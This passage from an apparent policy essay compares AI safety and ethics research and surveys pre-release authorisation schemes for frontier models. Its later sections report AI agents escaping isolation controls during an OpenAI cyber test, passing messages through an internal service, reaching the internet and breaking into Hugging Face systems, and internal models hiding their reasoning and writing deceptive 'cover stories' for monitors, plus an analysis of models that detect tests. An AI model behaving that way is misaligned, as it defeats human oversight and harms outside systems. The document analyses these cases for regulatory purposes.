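Co-authorship shows a similar split. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists followed by a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The links between the fields depend on very few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected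 authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 89.7%.

In the same data, though, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had written work that matched keywords from both lists. Some of that overlap may come from shared vocabulary, but the two groups don't seem to avoid each other's subjects.

Neither study shows that the fields compete, because separate groups of researchers can both grow. Showing that safety research takes something from ethics research would require evidence that researchers switched from ethics to safety, or that ethics research shrank where safety research grew. Roytburg and Miller set out the distraction argument, including the charge that the distraction leads to "deferred justice", but they don't try to settle it. Neither field dominates their sample, which contains 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics.

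The separation probably leads to some duplicated work, since both fields study why models are hard to interpret and why tests of them often measure the wrong thing. Their safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a learning algorithm both private and resistant to tampering is harder than achieving either alone. An engineer who knows about only one of these aims won't notice when pursuing it compromises the other.

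### Who gets the money

Competition should be easiest to see in funding, because a grant to one organisation can't also go to another. But the available figures can't be usefully compared. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of under $30 million a year for AI safety covers a single foundation at the start of the decade. On the present-harm side, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's effects on the public, without giving a timetable.

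Much of the spending is also hard to assign to one priority. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may use the same technique to protect a suicidal teenager and to block a would-be bioterrorist, so the spending could be classed as present-harm or catastrophic-risk work, depending on who does the accounting.

Individual grants show no sudden collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's DAIR Institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. But these grants come from one sympathetic funder, and they can't show what either group would have received without the talk of extinction. Foundations also plan well ahead,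 so a shift in their priorities might not have affected grants by the summer of 2023.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study and acknowledge that it may be one of the main causes of the hostility. That seems quite likely, because people who lose grants to the other side have direct evidence that the two priorities compete.

### What governments do

The critics' best example and a good counterexample both come from governments in the autumn of 2023. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one was about effects on society. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. The order could include nearly everything because it ran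 to more than a hundred pages, whereas the summit had room for only a few subjects.

Some legislators took the distraction claim seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that in 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. The committee accepted that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. The same paper argues that both framings neglect the global South, where disinformation was already doing damage in Kenya before today's language models existed. People in the global South could lose out whichever priority British policymakers choose.

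There has been little federal law on either present harms or catastrophic risks from AI, so present-harm laws haven't lost out to catastrophic-risk laws. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating them. This fits Gebru's account, in which frightening talk helps companies avoid rules. It fits equally well if the industry lobbies against all rules and would have done so with or without such talk. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what the lobbyists said in private meetings.

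American states have acted on both priorities. California passed its law on catastrophic risk in 2025, and Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexual images in 2026. The two priorities compete most clearly when a bill trades one protection for another, for example by adding rules for frontier models while cancelling rules on discrimination, because lawmakers then have to choose between them.

So the distraction claim looks weak for public opinion and unproven for research and funding. It sometimes holds for governments, when they have a single agenda to fill or a single bill to negotiate.

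### When present harms add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who gave the earlier example of Mandy the loan applicant, thinks the two concerns may be less separate than either side supposes. In a paper on AI existential risk, she distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a very capable system takes over more or less at once. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, none of which could end civilisation alone.

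On the accumulative route, AI-generated lies make people trust news and elections less, surveillance and job losses turn citizens against their governments, and hastily deployed software leaves security holes in essential services. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. Then a shock that a healthy society would have survived, perhaps an attack on the power grid, causes the weakened society to collapse and never recover.

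Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest placing today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on a "common continuum of power asymmetry and loss of human agency". If that is right, someone who works on disinformation is already working on existential risk, and longtermists and present-harm ethicists have less to disagree about.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a severe shock in the next decade. With healthy institutions, 1% of such shocks would end in permanent collapse, and with badly weakened ones, 3% would. The risk of collapse is then 0.1% (10% × 1%) with healthy institutions and 0.3% with weakened ones, so the weakening triples the risk even though a shock is no more likely.

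A government with weakened institutions can reduce the risk of collapse in two ways. Repairing half the damage lowers the chance of collapse after a shock from 3% to 2%, which cuts the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points. Halving the chance of a shock cuts it by 0.15 points. The government still has to rank the two. If they cost the same, it should start by reducing the chance of a shock, and if repairs are much cheaper, it should start with repairs. Progress on one also reduces the gain from the other. Once institutions are fully healthy, halving the chance of a shock cuts the overall risk by only 0.05 points.

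The idea also ranks present harms in an order that present-harm ethicists would not always like. A security hole in the electricity network matters a great deal on this account. Biased software that turns down a few hundred job applicants matters much less, unless it makes many other people lose faith in employers or the courts. But a Dutch mother who lost her childcare allowance had a complaint against the state whether or not her poverty made the Netherlands more fragile. Counting her case as a small contribution to existential risk gives longtermists a reason to care about it, but that reason has little to do with her complaint.

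Present harms do not always weaken institutions. The Dutch scandal brought down a government and led to compensation for the parents. Harms from chatbots may also be prompting a response, if stories about suicides are what finally led people to search for "AI regulation". Kasirzadeh's account requires harms to accumulate faster than societies can respond. That is possible, and perhaps more likely with AI than with older technologies because AI is spreading so fast, but it is a forecast and needs evidence.

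The last step, from collapse to existential catastrophe, is the hardest to believe. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and even a collapse that kills millions may not be. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its population. The argument is more convincing as an account of how present harms could make ordinary disasters much worse, and many catastrophic-risk ethicists would consider that reason enough to care about those harms. It gives someone who mainly fears a sudden takeover no reason to care about them, unless the institutions those harms weaken are also the ones that would stop a takeover.

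### A lawsuit with both complaints in it

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups are Public Citizen, a consumer group that also campaigns on medicine prices and money in politics; Heat Initiative, which works on children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson describes the coalition as online safety and consumer advocacy groups, which most people would not expect to bring a lawsuit about human extinction.

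The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. They allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. They cite cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out and warn that humanity could permanently lose control of the technology. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself. When the suit was filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled on the claims.

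The plaintiffs use the executives' own warnings as evidence against the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Lennard, by contrast, considers such statements a convenient way for companies to change the subject. If the case progresses, executives may become more careful about what they say.

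The plaintiffs also say that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This is weak evidence that the two priorities compete, because the plaintiffs have a legal reason to say it. Under this law, a private group can sue only if it has lost money or property, and staff time spent on a new threat can count as such a loss. Even if the claim is true, the work they set aside may have had nothing to do with AI.

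A freeze would help some members of this coalition more than others. It would stop the next model, which is what people who fear an AI takeover want most. Like the pause proposed in 2023, it would do little about products already on sale, such as the chatbot in which a family's child confided. The groups can avoid ranking their concerns while they demand action on all of them. If the companies offered strong protections for children in exchange for dropping the freeze, the plaintiffs would have to decide which complaint to put first.

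## What authorisation before release requires

Authorisation before release is more selective than the freeze that the four nonprofits want, which would stop every new model, dangerous or not. Under authorisation, a developer may not make an AI system available until a public authority, or a body the authority recognises, has approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for applying this rule to frontier models, calls it "approval regulation" and adds that the regulator should base its decision on experiments with the product itself.

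If the regulator does nothing, a product that needs authorisation stays off the market, whereas under most other rules the developer can go ahead. Under notification, a developer tells the authority about a new model and then releases it, sometimes after a waiting period. Registration puts the model on an official list. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill, which combines the two. Developers would register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, access to them at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 a day.

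In a voluntary review, officials test a model only if its developer agrees. With self-certification, the developer checks its own product against official requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. Under liability after the fact, nobody has to check the product before release, but people who are harmed can sue, as the families of the chatbot users who died by suicide have done.

A law can make testing compulsory without requiring authorisation for release. S. 2938, a Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it complied with a federal testing programme. The developer would comply by taking part, even if its model did very badly in the tests.

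### Six choices

Anyone drafting an authorisation rule has to settle six things:

1. The trigger, or which systems need permission. It could be the computing power used in training, what a model can do, what people use it for, or whether the public has access to it.
2. The evidence that somebody has to produce, such as low error rates or proof that a model can't help make a weapon.
3. The burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer bears it, doubt leads to refusal. If the government bears it, doubt leads to release.
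4. The decider, who might be a minister, an independent agency, an intelligence service, a licensed private inspector or the developer itself.
5. The power to refuse, including whether a developer can appeal.
6. The duties after release, such as reporting accidents, testing again after an update or withdrawing the product.

One weak choice in the design of an authorisation scheme can undo the others. For example, a regulator with full power to refuse authorisation will seldom use that power if it must prove within a few weeks that a system is dangerous.

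### How drug approval works

Most proposals for authorising AI borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Certified Safe* recounts how the agency got its powers. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

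Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which fell slightly short of requiring authorisation. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. Congress responded in 1962 by giving the FDA 180 days to review an application, requiring evidence that a drug was effective as well as safe, and making companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

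A drug company now starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials and waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop them. The first trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers, the next ones up to several hundred patients, and the last ones hundreds or thousands. The company submits the results, FDA scientists re-examine the data, and the agency either approves the drug for a stated use or sends a letter listing what is wrong. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can order further studies or withdraw the drug.

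The company bears the burden of proof throughout. The trigger is also simple, since every new drug needs approval, however small its maker.

Differences between AI models and drugs make this harder to copy. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no list of uses to test it against, which is the problem Gebru and Torres raised about systems with undefined applications. A developer can also retrain a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools, whereas a pill has the same ingredients a year after approval. Withdrawal works much better for drugs, too. In 1937 inspectors collected the 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine that remained, but nobody can collect every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

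Testing a chatbot can also require a far larger sample than testing a medicine. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that the side effect's true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (3 divided by 3,000), which is often good enough for a medicine. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day and fails dangerously once in a million would fail dangerously a thousand times a day. Ruling out that failure rate with the same confidence takes about three million tests without a dangerous failure. Developers can run that many automated tests far more easily than they could recruit three million patients, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

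### A certificate for a frontier model

*Certified Safe* takes most of its detail from aviation instead. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design. The proposed process for AI applies to any model whose planned training would use more computing power than some large threshold, and it has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and predicts how its abilities will grow. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures and then authorises training.
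2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists every requirement for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card setting out the conditions of release, together with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

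One requirement might be that a model gives amateurs no significant help in making a dangerous virus. To test this, the developer could ask two groups of amateurs to plan the work, one with the model and one without, and have biologists compare the plans.

Writing a complete list of such requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each are two of the five main challenges that *Certified Safe* identifies. The others are developers who deploy a model without permission, for instance inside the company; a computing threshold that may cover harmless models; and the burden the process places on American innovation. A threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

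*Certified Safe* supports the aviation model by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, but it excludes the 67 people killed in a collision over Washington in January 2025 and the 346 who died in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft belonging to foreign airlines crashed. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A similar arrangement would be tempting for AI, because the people who understand a new model best usually work for its developer.

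### The American order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners may get access well before the public does.

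An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order expressly bars reading its section on frontier models as authorising a mandatory licence. It also sets no standard for covered models to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

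The review is voluntary on paper, but events in the same month made it look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it forced Anthropic to remove both models from public access.

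Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

This is why critics speak of a de facto licence. They include two think tanks that seldom agree on regulation, the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. The latter's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as really establishing an involuntary system of preapproval.

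The description fits what happened to OpenAI, which wanted to release a model widely and waited until the government agreed. But the power to stop a release came from export controls, not from the order, and two cases don't show what would happen to a company that refused a request. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not create a mandatory licence without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That protects only a developer willing to sue the government, and OpenAI chose to wait.

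The American system also lacks much of what a licence normally has, judged by the six choices. It has no published standard, and companies can't easily tell who bears the burden of proof or where to appeal. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

The administration finalised the framework for voluntary access in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, worries that a president could secretly favour one company over its rival. While the rules are secret, outsiders can't check whether that has happened.

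### Bills in Congress

Legislators have proposed replacing this arrangement with powers set out in law. In September 2026 opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models, compared with 30 days under the executive order. Longer access would help a board find problems, but to stop a release it would also need the power to refuse authorisation.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed such a power while negotiating another bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, added that it would cover only the most advanced models and let the government block those it judged unsafe,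 subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text by 14 September and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

A power to block falls short of authorisation, because a company may release its model unless the government acts in time. It is less clear who would bear the burden of proof. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would put some of the burden on the company, but the government might still have to defend its refusal in court. The draft bill would also override state AI laws, which could cancel protections that states have already passed.

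The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a House bill from July, would leave the decision to licensed private verifiers, who would assess a developer's safety framework, meaning its written procedures for managing risk. This resembles inspecting a drug company's quality controls more than testing each drug.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House, goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This final approval is authorisation in the full sense. Individuals who broke the law could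 go to prison for up to 20 years.

The boundary between the ban and the approval process is uncertain. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict official could apply that definition to models already on sale. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. If the department read these terms broadly, it might have few advanced models left to approve.

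Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four groups that sued in November for a freeze on new models, declined to endorse it and asked for a more measured approach. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

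### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bases its requirements mainly on how a system is used. Its high-risk category includes software for hiring, credit scoring, border control and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against legal requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

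For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration. Independent assessors, known as notified bodies, check some systems, including certain biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval. National authorities can later investigate a system and order it off the market. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment after a substantial change.

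Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act. When a model passes a threshold of training computation, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must then assess and reduce the model's risks. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can restrict or recall it later.

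In China, the requirements depend on a service's audience. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public on the mainland have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Research and purely internal uses are exempt. Companies test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, which range from discrimination to inciting people to overthrow the state. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

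In practice, a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept its filing before launching. In an opinion piece warning Americans against licensing, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, writes that the government "holds veto power" over which AI products citizens can use. That description matches how the filing system works. After launch, companies must label generated content and deal with illegal material.

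The table sets these regimes beside drug approval.

| Regime | Trigger | Evidence | Burden of proof | Decider | Power to refuse | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Any new drug | Trials of safety and effectiveness | Company | FDA | Yes | Report side effects, do further studies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber ability | Classified benchmark, no pass mark | Not assigned | NSA, on coverage only | None in the order | None |
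| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Reasonable steps against catastrophe | Unsettled | Federal government | Yes, with court challenge | Unsettled |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI | Rules not yet written | Developer | New federal department | Yes | Monitoring for dangerous abilities |
| EU high-risk rules | Listed uses and products | Compliance with legal requirements | Provider | Usually the provider | Only where an outside body decides | Monitor, report serious incidents |
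| Chinese generative AI rules | Public services that could sway opinion | Security assessment, content tests | Provider | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, in practice | Label content, deal with illegal material |

What triggers a check matters as much as how strict the check is. A program like the Dutch tax authority's, which scored parents' applications for fraud risk, can't hack computers and is far less advanced than frontier models, so none of the three American regimes in the table would cover it. The Chinese rules wouldn't either, because the program doesn't generate content for the public. The EU would probably class it as high-risk, but an authority that built its own program could usually certify it without an outside assessor.

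A powerful new chatbot gets almost the opposite treatment. Under the Sanders and Casar bill it would need approval, if the ban did not cover it. In China it would need the regulator's acceptance, while in the EU its developer would only have to notify the Commission. None of these regimes would require an official to approve both systems before release.

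## How catastrophic-risk ethicists would judge authorisation

A catastrophic-risk ethicist would worry much more about the chatbot than about the benefits program, because no fraud score could kill millions of people. She would want an authorisation rule to start with frontier models and require developers to prove that each one is safe. She would also object that a rule covering only release might come too late, because a company trains a model, and usually lets its own staff use it, before asking to release it.

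### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. A stricter regulator approves fewer dangerous models but also refuses more safe ones.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, one of which would kill everyone if released. A lenient review has a 50% chance of catching that model and wrongly refuses 10 safe ones. A strict review has a 90% chance of catching it and wrongly refuses 200. The strict review denies the public 190 more useful models but cuts the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, which saves an expected 3.2 billion of the 8 billion people now alive. The lenient review would be better only if those 190 models would have saved more than about 17 million people each, on average.

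These figures are invented, and anyone who thinks that none of the 1,000 models could be deadly will prefer the lenient review. Besides the size of the loss, another reason to lean towards refusal is that it can be reversed, while extinction can't. A developer whose safe model is refused can run more tests and apply again, and the regulator can then approve it with better evidence.

Wrongly refusing to authorise a model still does harm, some of it permanent, such as the death of a patient whom the model would have helped save. Officials may easily overlook this harm. The public blames a drug regulator for deaths from a medicine it approved, but hardly anyone can name the people who died waiting for one. A catastrophic-risk ethicist should want deaths from wrong refusals counted, because otherwise refusal will seem harmless.

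### When delay is worth it

The calculation is simple to state. Delay is worth it when the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the benefit that people give up by waiting:

Δ*p* × *L* > *B*

Here Δ*p* is the reduction in probability, *L* is the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and *B* is the number the model would have saved during the delay.

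Suppose that a new model would save 100,000 lives a year by improving medical diagnosis, and that a review would hold it back for six months. *B* is then 50,000. For someone who counts only existing people, the delay is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × 8,000,000,000 > 50,000

so the review has to cut the risk by more than 1 in 160,000. With Greaves and MacAskill's low figure of 10¹⁴ future lives, the condition becomes

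Δ*p* × 100,000,000,000,000 > 50,000

and any cut of more than 1 in 2 billion is enough.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how much risk it removes, which can be well below the risk the model carries. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone and the review would catch the problem nine times in ten, it removes a risk of about 1 in 110,000, and the delay is worthwhile whether or not future people count. If the review would catch the problem only half the time, it removes a risk of 1 in 200,000. A longtermist should still insist on that review, but someone who counts only existing people should skip it.

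The 50,000 patients cited by opponents of delay are real, which is why the formula includes *B*. But a short review could be reasonable even for a model that could prevent every death worldwide. Roughly 31 million people die every six months, so a six-month review would have to cut the risk to existing people by about 0.4 percentage points to justify the delay. Holding the same model back for twenty years would require a cut of more than 15 points, so the objection is much stronger against long pauses, as Bostrom's timing model also suggests.

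Like any precaution based on enormous stakes, the longtermist calculation is weak because a change in risk too small to measure can justify waiting or not waiting. The 50,000 patients hardly affect a longtermist's answer, so she needs a reason to think officials will learn something useful in those six months.

### Why release may be too late

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case in *Frontier AI Regulation* for regulating more than the release of AI models. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse, and models spread fast. In February 2023, for example,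 Meta let researchers apply for a copy of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

Under authorisation, a company would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. A deployment licence alone might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies first test models on staff and hired testers. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it to invent products to sell.

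Governments already control development in a few other fields. In the United States, people who test experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who handle certain highly dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

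They didn't think the models of 2023 justified any of this. They reserved licensing for activities where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes how they wrote files to an internal service for downloading software and used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They reached the internet through the same service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule requiring authorisation before release would not have applied to it.

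Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence.

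On 20 September another agent got online through a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Reviews before staff use

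OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's handling of a model into research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI sees a large change in risk when staff start using a model. The model then leaves its sealed environment and can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and the company's own infrastructure.

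OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is close to what a catastrophic-risk ethicist would want, except that the company itself decides whether it has passed. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out its procedures for complying with Californian and EU law, also concentrates on release. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, but covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get round human oversight.

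Requiring authorisation at release will matter even less if companies stop releasing their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. They describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Some people want to keep such models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument for requiring authorisation before staff use. Outsiders can't judge how alarming the tests were because the sources are anonymous, but a licence for internal use could at least give a public official the right to find out.

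Licensing every experiment would be a mistake. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation could burden AI safety research and so worsen the problem it is meant to solve. A sensible rule would require authorisation for the largest training runs and before staff start using a model, but not for small experiments.

### What developers would have to show

A regulator can identify which models to worry about by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stricter duties begin. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In August it said its coming model Astra might be Critical for hacking. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments by developers to halt development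 if a worrying ability appears before they have safeguards ready. A licence could make such commitments binding.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested matching the conditions of a model's release to its risk. If a model could help create vaccines but also predict which germs would evade them, its developer might restrict it to beneficial uses and check who the users are. If a model could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer shouldn't release it and should consider deleting it. If tests found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, they would allow release with extra monitoring for perhaps a year. A stricter catastrophic-risk ethicist would object that this resolves the doubt in the developer's favour.

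She would probably ask for a safety case instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of a kind already used in other safety-critical industries. A developer could argue that its model isn't able to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. As models become more capable, developers can rely less on the first argument. Once staff use a model on live systems, containment alone isn't enough either, so the case depends heavily on showing that the model will behave well.

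OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes it hard to build them as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. A regulator that insisted on that rigour today would probably have to refuse every frontier model.

### Models that recognise tests

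Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety if a model can detect when it is being tested. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and the test exposes a dangerous model nine times in ten. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models can detect the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 18% of them. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the test.

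Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of evaluations and expects the main methods of checking their alignment to get worse (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

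Tests of ability are more reliable. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less informative, because the model might be hiding what it can do. OpenAI has partial remedies. It replays records of staff coding sessions, which may be harder for a model to distinguish from real work, and it uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as well as what it writes.

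Some critics of authorisation worry that a weak certificate is worse than none. A hospital that would have kept an unapproved model away from its patient records might connect an approved one. Anderljung and colleagues saw this danger in shallow audits and said outside testers need expertise, time and enough access to the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organisations that will assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

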